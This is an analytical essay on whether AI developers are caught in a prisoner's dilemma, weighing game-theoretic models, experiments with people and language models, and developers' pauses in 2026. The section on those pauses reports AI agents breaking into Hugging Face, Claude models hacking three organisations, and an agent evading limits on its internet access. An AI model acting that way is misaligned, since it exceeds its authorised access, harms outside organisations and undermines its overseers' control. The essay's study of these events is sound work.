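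Racing is certainly dominant in this model, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires both countries to prefer mutual slowing. Suppose a country reaches a capability of 10 if it slows and 20 if it races:

| ψ | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Deadlock |
| 1.5 | 5 | −5 | −10 | −20 | Prisoner's dilemma |

R exceeds P only if ψ is above 1, meaning that a country minds its rival's progress more than it values its own. If ψ is below 1, both countries are better off racing, so an agreement would gain them nothing.

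The formula leaves out the harm from losing control of AI. Catalini and colleagues argue that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a future one. If each country that raced also caused a harm of k to both countries, the game at ψ = 0.5 would be a prisoner's dilemma for k between 2.5 and 10. Above 10, both countries would slow without an agreement. The paper's conclusion that states are locked into a race therefore depends on governments giving little weight to a danger that the paper treats as serious.

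### Why the models disagree

The four models differ on three comparisons between payoffs:

| Model | Is T above R? | Is P above S? | Is R above P? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | If the gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared cost | Always | Always |
| Katzke and Futerman | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* | Only if catastrophe is not too costly | Unless catastrophe is very costly | Always |
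| Catalini and colleagues | Always | Always | Only if ψ is above 1 |

Most of the disagreement is about whether T is above R, and much of that depends on how decisive a victory would be. Abraham and colleagues hold that a larger first-mover advantage makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely, while Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage is what makes racing so dangerous. The models can differ because Abraham and colleagues assume that the danger does not depend on the prize. If c is instead a fixed fraction of A − B, the size of the prize cancels out, and with x = 20% the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if that fraction is below 30%. The result therefore depends on how fast the danger grows with the prize, which no one has measured.

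The models also differ on who suffers if control fails. Catalini and colleagues leave this harm out of their formula, while the other three papers treat it as a threat to both countries. A government might disagree with this, perhaps because it expected to shield its own population from most of the damage. If one country thought it would suffer only a quarter of a shared harm of 40, it would see the prisoner's dilemma in the top row of Abraham and colleagues' example, while its rival would see the stag hunt below. The first country would then race whatever its rival did, and the rival, expecting this, would race too.

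The size of the gap matters most to the country that is behind. Abraham and colleagues give both countries equal chances, so their model cannot produce a case where the leader pauses while the laggard races. Beliefs about the technology also matter. Katzke and Futerman assume both governments recognise what superintelligence could do, but a government that saw AI as an ordinary industry would have no reason to seek an agreement about superintelligence and might approach the danger without knowing it.

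Each model shows what a government would have to believe for a given game to follow, but not which game the United States and China are playing.

### What an agreement would need in each game

In a prisoner's dilemma, states need a substitute for the punishment that a domestic court would impose. In the example with c = 10, a country gains 14 by accelerating alone, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium if the penalty for doing so exceeds 14. For restraint to be the best move even when the rival accelerates, the penalty would have to exceed 24.

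The rival can punish cheating itself by racing too, if it finds out in time. Suppose it has a probability v of catching the cheat early enough to cancel the whole head start, so that both countries end up with P. The value of cheating then falls from 74 to 74 − 24v. Once v exceeds about 58%, this is less than the 60 from mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If v is lower, or if a short sprint could produce a lead that nobody can close, the states need some other penalty.

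In a stag hunt, neither country wants to cheat on a partner that is holding back, so they mainly need verification. Katzke and Futerman note that verification can be imperfect, because a state needs only enough confidence that the other will hold back to make restraint the better choice. In the example with c = 40, the required confidence is 60% without any monitoring. If each country has a 75% chance of catching the other in time, it falls to 15%, because a country loses less if the other cheats and gains less by cheating.

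Verification alone would not help if the laggard would race even if it knew that the leader had paused. The laggard needs a better payoff from restraint, which a share in the winner's benefits could provide. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, when the leader has an 88% chance of winning, the laggard pauses once the harm from a catastrophe reaches 3.6 if W is 1, but 2.2 if W is 0.7.

A domestic slowdown law could be part of an agreement between states. Katzke and Futerman describe a commitment in which one state promises restraint if the other does the same. A legislature could write that condition into the law, so that limits on its own developers took effect only when the other country imposed equivalent ones. The country would then be less likely to slow down alone, but its government would need a reliable way to tell whether the other country was enforcing its law.

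## Experiments with people and language models

Game-theoretic models assume that players work out their best move or copy whoever is doing better. Experiments can test this assumption because researchers set the payoffs and observe what players do.

### A race between two strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

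Each participant ran an imaginary company that was racing a stranger's company for technological supremacy. The rules were:

1. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward by 1 step, and Unsafe by 1.5 steps.
2. Each player also earns a small payoff for the round. Two safe players get 1 each and two unsafe players get 2 each. If they choose differently, the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.
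3. Both then see what the other chose and how far each has got.
4. After the fifth round and every later one, the race ends with a probability of 20%, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
5. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100. Players who are level get 50 each.
6. A player who wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe. A player who loses the race cannot suffer a setback.

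Each pair played under a single maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The prize of 100 was worth £2. Participants also got £2 for taking part, and their total bonus could not exceed £5.

### From a deadlock to a dilemma

A single round is a deadlock, with T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Over a whole race, the risk of a setback changes the comparison:

- Two players who are always safe share the prize and earn 1 in each of nine rounds, which gives each of them 50 + 9 = 59.
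- Two players who are always unsafe get 50 + 18 = 68 each, but keep it only with probability 1 − r, where r is the maximum risk.

Mutual safety is therefore worth more when 59 exceeds 68(1 − r), which happens once r is above 9/68, or about 13%.

If only one player is always unsafe, that player expects (1 − r) × 121.6, made up of the whole prize and nine payoffs of 2.4. The safe player gets 5.4. The totals then give a different game at each level of risk, including 30%, which the researchers did not test:

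| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% (not tested) | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

With only these two strategies, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the maximum risk is between about 13% and 52%, and none of the three treatments was in that range.

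But participants could switch between rounds, which restored the temptation to be unsafe. A player who is unsafe once and safe in the other eight rounds beats an always-safe rival by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one unsafe round in nine carries only a 10% chance of a setback. The player's expected payoff is 0.9 × (100 + 2.4 + 8), or about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe. In all three treatments, two players who had agreed to be safe throughout would each have had a strong reason to cheat.

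At a maximum risk of 90%, a player can also do better by losing on purpose. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player who is safe in the first round and unsafe in the next eight finishes half a step behind, with a payoff of 16.6. Being unsafe in every round would produce a tie, but a payoff of only 6.8. In a real race, trailing would not protect a developer from a catastrophe caused by the leader's system.

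### What people did

The researchers preregistered predictions that people would choose more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. In a 10% treatment added later, people did choose Unsafe more often than in the other two.

An evolutionary model of the same game predicts a much sharper response. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed that model in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Two of them had also run the experiment with people.

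| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices by people, from the second round on | Unsafe choices in the evolutionary model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 56% | 2% |

This result casts doubt on any argument that assumes players weigh expected losses. For someone who wins by being unsafe throughout, raising the risk from 60% to 90% increases the expected loss by half, yet people behaved the same. A legal penalty also works by adding to the expected loss, so it may change behaviour less than the payoffs imply. A company with lawyers and a finance department might respond more than someone playing for £2.

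People seemed to respond more to each other. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Players who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. Copying a rival's last move is common in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments too, and a voluntary slowdown would depend on it. But it also means that one unsafe move can lead to a series of them.

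The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. In the same regression, the effect was reversed for players who had just been unsafe, and each step *ahead* raised the odds by about a fifth. One possible reason is that players get ahead by being unsafe, so the leaders include many who would have chosen Unsafe anyway.

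The researchers looked for all these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. The link with the rival's last move also weakens when a regression accounts for each pair's general level of unsafe play, so differences between pairs may explain some of it.

The design leaves out the danger to rivals and the public, since unsafe players endanger only themselves. People who care about others might be more careful if their choices put others at risk, but someone who cared only about the money would ignore that harm. The participants also made quick decisions alone, while a developer's decisions involve executives, boards and investors. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have acted without one.

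No treatment included a punishment, a regulator or an agreement to slow. The paper leaves monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns to later work.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race, each against itself. GPT-5-nano was the most cautious over the first five rounds, choosing Unsafe 17% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 22% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, close to the 56% rate among people. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

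The models also reacted to risk in different ways. These are the shares of unsafe choices over whole races for the five models with full figures:

| Model | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

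Claude Opus 5 had the simplest policy, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

People varied far more than any one model. The researchers grouped similar opening sequences of five rounds into eleven patterns, all of which occurred among people. Every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them, and 95% of those by GPT-5-nano fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano was about as unsafe as people on average, but it behaved differently. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, but a very poor predictor of what GPT-5.4-nano would do.

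Describing a company's executive in the instructions as highly tolerant of risk, rather than highly averse to it, raised the language models' share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to gamble was almost unrelated to how they played.

The paper also extends the race to between three and five companies, using two of the models:

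| Model | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither language model became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew, although most theoretical models predict more danger with more developers. This is weak evidence against those predictions, because the payoffs for each round also changed with the number of companies, and there were only ten races for each combination of language model, risk and group size.

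It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. When the researchers changed the story but kept the same rules, the share of its choices that were unsafe ranged from zero to about a third. A model's choices in this race may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt as much as any strategy, and they are a poor guide to what the company that built the model would do.

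### Prisoner's dilemmas told as stories

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 short scenarios, 490 of them prisoner's dilemmas. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. The models cooperated in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas on average, ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus. When the researchers removed the stories and gave only the payoffs, the models defected about 91% of the time.

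They also tested five institutions in the scenarios, including binding contracts, penalties for breaking an agreement, and a trusted mediator who recommends a move to each side. Across six models and all types of game, each institution raised the share of choices that were best for the two players together. The gain was 3 percentage points for contracts and 31 for the mediator.

In chicken, however, mutual crashes rose from 6% to 38% when the models could make contracts and to 26% when they could exchange messages. Models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight, which is the best response to a player who swerves. If developers were playing chicken, a credible promise by one to slow down could encourage another to race, so assurance without a penalty might backfire.

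These institutions existed only as text in a prompt. The models lost nothing by breaking an agreement, and they did not have to learn from experience whether the penalty was real.

### Experiments with real punishment

Economists have tested punishment for decades with public goods games, which people play for money. Each member of a group receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members. The group earns most if everyone gives everything, but each member earns more by giving nothing, as in a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

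In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, people chose each round between a group whose members could punish and reward each other and a group whose members could not. Many preferred the group without sanctions at first, but by the final rounds 93% were in the group with sanctions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the design with language models, gives people's average contribution as 18.3 tokens out of 20. The 2006 results are some of the best experimental evidence that players in a dilemma may come to want a rule that binds them all.

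The payoffs in the version for language models show how punishment works. Seven players have 20 tokens each, and the experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6. Suppose all seven are in the group with sanctions:

1. A player who gives nothing saves 20 tokens but loses a seventh of the 32 that those tokens would have become, or about 4.6. The gain from free-riding is about 15.4.
2. Each token that another member spends on punishment takes 3 from the free-rider. If all six others spend one token, the free-rider loses 18, and free-riding no longer pays.
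3. If only five of them do so, the free-rider loses 15 and still comes out slightly ahead.

Each member would rather leave the punishing to the other five, so punishment creates a second dilemma. It also takes a combined 24 tokens from the six punishers and the free-rider, twice the 12 that the missing contribution would have added to the group's total earnings. The group benefits only if the punishment, or the fear of it, prevents enough free-riding in later rounds.

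The language models differed as widely here as in the race. Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 tokens on average and nearly always chose the group with sanctions, while o1-mini gave 5.4 and chose that group 28% of the time. GPT-4o also nearly always chose it, but used rewards and almost never punished, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. These models are all older, and newer ones might behave differently.

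*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested whether punishment is worth its cost in a much larger experiment with people. It compared games with and without punishment across 360 experimental conditions. The 7,100 participants played in groups of 2 to 20 for up to 30 rounds. The researchers measured efficiency on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything.

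| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, main experiments | 73% | 80% |
| Contributions, follow-up experiments | 74% | 82% |
| Efficiency, main experiments | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Efficiency, follow-up experiments | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Punishment made people contribute more but left groups slightly poorer on average, although the fall in efficiency in the follow-up was not quite statistically significant. The effect varied widely in the follow-up, where punishment raised efficiency from 0.63 to 0.81 in one setting and cut it from 0.72 to 0.40 in another. The best predictor of the effect was whether group members could talk to each other.

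Participants in these experiments paid to punish each other, which is closer to developers or countries retaliating by racing than to a regulator imposing a fine. A fine transfers money to the state instead of destroying it, and a regulator with its own budget does not need a volunteer to pay for the punishment. The higher contributions therefore support the claim that penalties change behaviour, but the loss of efficiency is a stronger argument against relying on retaliation than against relying on law.

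## What AI developers have done under competition

If racing were every developer's best move, no developer would slow down alone, and in 2023 none did. That March, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and the leading developers carried on. This is weak evidence of a prisoner's dilemma, because developers in deadlock, who saw no use in a pause, would also have carried on. Amodei (2026) expresses that view in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explaining that slowing down "made little sense" at that time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

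By 2026, the heads of several developers were saying that they wanted a slower pace, so their conduct that year is a better test.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Developers publish policies on the safeguards they will put in place before they train or release more dangerous models. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, and must announce the adjustment publicly.

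Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Firstpost, it once required the company to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outpaced the company's safety controls, but the third version, released in February 2026, dropped that requirement. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI's clause resembles the threat that sustains cooperation in a repeated game, because a rival that drops its safeguards can expect OpenAI to relax some of its own. The clause could also spread carelessness from one company to another, much as an unsafe move by one player in the race experiment tended to precede an unsafe move by the other.

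Anthropic's condition is closer to the models in which pausing is viable only for a leader with a comfortable lead. In November, Amodei wrote that frontier companies in the United States are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition may seldom be met. The change also shows how little a voluntary pledge binds the company that makes it. Anthropic removed its promise before the most serious incidents of 2026, and no outside body could prevent the removal.

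### Pauses and delays in 2026

Developers nonetheless held back several times that year, at different stages of development. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks. A developer can also delay the release of a finished model.

Anthropic did the last of these with its Mythos models, which were good at hacking. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's account that the company had the models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei said Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

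The next pauses followed incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's post *Path to Astra*. During the hold, Heath (2026) wrote in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that OpenAI was studying what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI's expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored, an increase that continues after a pause ends.

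Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 31 August, the company revealed that it had paused some work as a result. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that it paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and, for several weeks, stopped using the riskier environments in which those models practised tasks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the announcement. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features.

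By 25 September, OpenAI had paused work again, stopping all other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that had evaded limits on its internet access five days earlier, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September, news outlets reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU attributed that decision to concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

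The clearest case of a developer slowing without an incident came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. StanislavKrym (2026) reprinted the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, so that Anthropic could improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a thief could copy to run the model. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

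Anthropic used the time to change its staffing and computing systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

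The same essay announced a separate hold on the general release of new frontier models. Some news reports confused this hold with the pretraining delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's reason for the hold, which was that the classifiers Anthropic uses to detect misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its controls.

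| Developer | Made public | What it held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April | General release of Mythos models | February to June | Cyber safeguards not ready |
| OpenAI | 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Attack on Hugging Face and signs of misalignment |
| Anthropic | 31 August | Riskier training environments and some cyber tests | Several weeks for the training environments | Claude's attacks on three organisations |
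| OpenAI | By 25 September | Training and tool-using work with its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards | Agents' unauthorised internet activity |
| OpenAI | 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date | Unauthorised behaviour in tests |
| Anthropic | 26 October | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |
| Anthropic | 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Until its classifiers improve | Classifiers not good enough |

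The prediction that no developer will slow alone is therefore false if even short delays count. But in most of these cases the company continued its other work, and in nearly all of them it was responding to a fault it had found in its own systems or safeguards.

### What rivals released meanwhile

Google released models quickly that same autumn. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Anthropic's delay, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

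Those releases show that a developer that holds back risks letting competitors catch up, but not that Google sped up because Anthropic slowed down. Training a frontier model can take months, so Google must have made most of the relevant decisions before it could have known about the delay. Chinese companies were catching up too. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software, an ability that was part of the reason Anthropic had kept Mythos from general release for four months.

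The companies that paused kept launching products. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the hold on its largest training run ended. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The pretraining delay held up a model that was months from release anyway.

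It is also unclear whether Anthropic slowed down overall. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked inside the company from August to October. According to Tech Trenches, METR found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

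Starting one pretraining run late is not enough to lower a developer's rate of progress. If Anthropic kept up the doubled pace for a year but lost six weeks completely, it would make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks as it used to make in 92. That is about 12% less than it would have made without the delay, but still much more than it made the year before. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers can improve existing models while a pretraining run waits.

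### Calls to slow down together

Developers asked for much more than they did on their own. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatures when it was published on July 28. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown.

The signatories included Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Fortune (2026) also names Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI supported the letter as a company. In a statement included in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that the world might need to slow AI progress "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.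 Signing the letter did not commit anyone to slowing down, so people who expected to keep racing could sign it without contradicting themselves.

Amodei's essay of 12 September went further. It argued that capabilities had to advance more slowly now, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the attack on Hugging Face suggested to him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

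1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek similar coordination with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, which let outsiders check more of its work but did not require it to slow down. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is what a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would want from an agreement.

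Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* quotes his promise that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right" but promised nothing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, adds that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Admitting evaluators is the easiest step to take alone, and within a day or so Anthropic's main rival had promised to match it, but nobody offered to slow progress unilaterally.

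In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises both companies for letting evaluators in but says neither has given them the full access an employee has, because each has intellectual property to protect. If he is right, competition weakened even a commitment that did not limit the companies' speed.

By the end of November, Anthropic had added a rule for itself: after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones. Safety work is exempt, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the rule as experimental. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The difference is consistent with Anthropic being willing to wait longer if its rivals had to wait too, though an experiment might start small for other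 reasons.

On the same day, OpenAI published a statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to promise the same. Tech Trenches points out that the statement sets no threshold or timeline and names no body to enforce it.

### Whether the delays refute the dilemma

Anthropic's pretraining delay is the best evidence against the dilemma. No incident forced it, no rival had promised to match it, and Google was releasing strong models at the time. It may also have been expensive. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. If the next model comes out six weeks late, the delay would take up nearly a quarter of a six-month period and about half of a three-month lead.

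But the delay also benefited Anthropic. A rival that stole the weights could match Anthropic's model without paying to train it, so better security protects Anthropic's lead as well as the public. A developer whose model attacks outside organisations can lose customers and face lawsuits. A company that cared only about profit might therefore accept some delay, as a carmaker delays a car with faulty brakes. The prisoner's dilemma applies to further precautions that would mostly benefit everyone else.

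Amodei adds another benefit, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, a developer that acts responsibly alone gains talented staff and some influence over its rivals, which raises S, its payoff for slowing alone. Altman's promise about evaluators fits this account. Nobody has measured the effect on recruitment, however. A practice that attracts staff without slowing research is also much easier for a rival to copy than a six-week delay.

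A developer can also slow a little while still believing that it must not stop. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley gives the example of a developer that thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if it builds AI quickly itself, but only 60% if someone else does. Stopping would lower the chance to 60%, because a rival would build AI anyway.

His example can be extended to a short delay. Suppose that the developer has a 60% chance of finishing first, and that a delay would cut this to 50%:

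- Without the delay, the chance of a good outcome is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 60% = 72%.
- With the delay, it is half the developer's own chance of success plus half of 60%. This exceeds 72% if the extra time raises the developer's own chance above 84%.

A delay that raised its chance from 80% to 85% would therefore be worthwhile, although stopping altogether would not. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one company's short delay does not refute the claim that developers cannot stop alone. The dilemma omits short delays because its only two moves are slow and race.

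The example also depends on the developer's confidence that it is safer than its rivals. Several developers could each believe this about themselves, as the sprinters do in Grace's thin-ice analogy.

### Whether developers slow only when it is cheap

Another reading is that developers hold back when an incident leaves them little choice or when they have a large enough lead to do so. Three of the seven cases in the table followed unauthorised activity outside the company. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company, continuing unchanged could have led to further attacks and pressure from regulators, so pausing may have been the better choice even for a developer that did not care about anyone else's safety.

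Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. If a pause only restores the previous state of safety, developers may then resume the race at the same speed.

The size of a developer's lead could explain some of the other cases. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for about four months when, by Amodei's account, it was several months ahead. Its later pretraining delay was much shorter. Karpf (2026), who criticised the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. The pattern matches the condition in Anthropic's February policy and the models in which a leader can do more for safety than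 a close competitor can. Still, the two delays affected different stages of development, and two cases from one company cannot establish a rule.

Anthropic's statements to investors also suggest that it feels pressure to race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its prospectus as saying that pacing beyond embedded evaluators has to apply across the industry. He also says that the company presents recursive self-improvement as central to its business and claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't pursue it. Investors may sue over risks that a prospectus leaves out, so the document may be gloomier than the managers' private opinion. But a company that believed it would lose without recursive self-improvement would expect a long unilateral slowdown to be very costly.

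The pretraining delay does not fit this reading perfectly. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race, and Anthropic accepted the delay although no incident had prompted it. The delay was a small sacrifice only compared with a longer pause.

### Whether the delays were publicity

Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November. Critics had already suggested that the September essay was marketing for the offering. Warning about a product's power also advertises that power, and a reputation for caution may appeal to customers who fear an accident.

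The order of events makes this a weaker explanation of the pretraining delay. Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the prospectus disclosed the delay and warned that safety measures might slow the company's progress against competitors, so investors first read about the delay as a risk. Amodei's essay, which presented the delay as responsible conduct, came out eleven days after trading began, too late to raise the price of the shares in the sale.

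Tech Trenches makes the strongest case for suspicion. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Tech Trenches still believes that the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the time on later stages of their training anyway. In that case, the delay would be real but would barely slow Anthropic down.

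The share price is inconclusive too. It rose by about 7% on the day of the November essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason. A publicity motive tied to a share sale also explains little about why OpenAI paused training and shelved a model, since it did not plan to list its shares until 2027.

A developer that publicizes its caution may still be sincere, since it has to tell its rivals what it has done if it hopes to influence them by example. The size of its sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than the timing of its announcement, but outsiders need access to training schedules and computing records to measure what the developer gave up.

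### What the companies would have done without rivals

The prisoner's dilemma predicts that developers slow down less than they would if they could all slow down together. Even complete records would not be enough to test this directly, because they would not show how long Anthropic would have waited if Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers had agreed to wait too, or had never existed.

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research. Anthropic's own delay was for six weeks. Competition would produce this gap if it pushed developers to move faster than they prefer. But the gap would also appear if a developer was in a stag hunt and did not trust its rivals to slow down, or if it overstated its wish for a slowdown because it could do so without having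 to act on it.

Amodei's view of a complete pause is harder to interpret. In January, he agreed with Hassabis that he would favour pausing if every competitor paused. In November, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei is thinking of a pause that China would not join, and wants him to say whether an indefinite pause by everyone would be desirable. If Amodei said no, Anthropic and the supporters of a pause would disagree about R, the payoff when everyone slows, and a guarantee that rivals would stop could not persuade Anthropic to stop.

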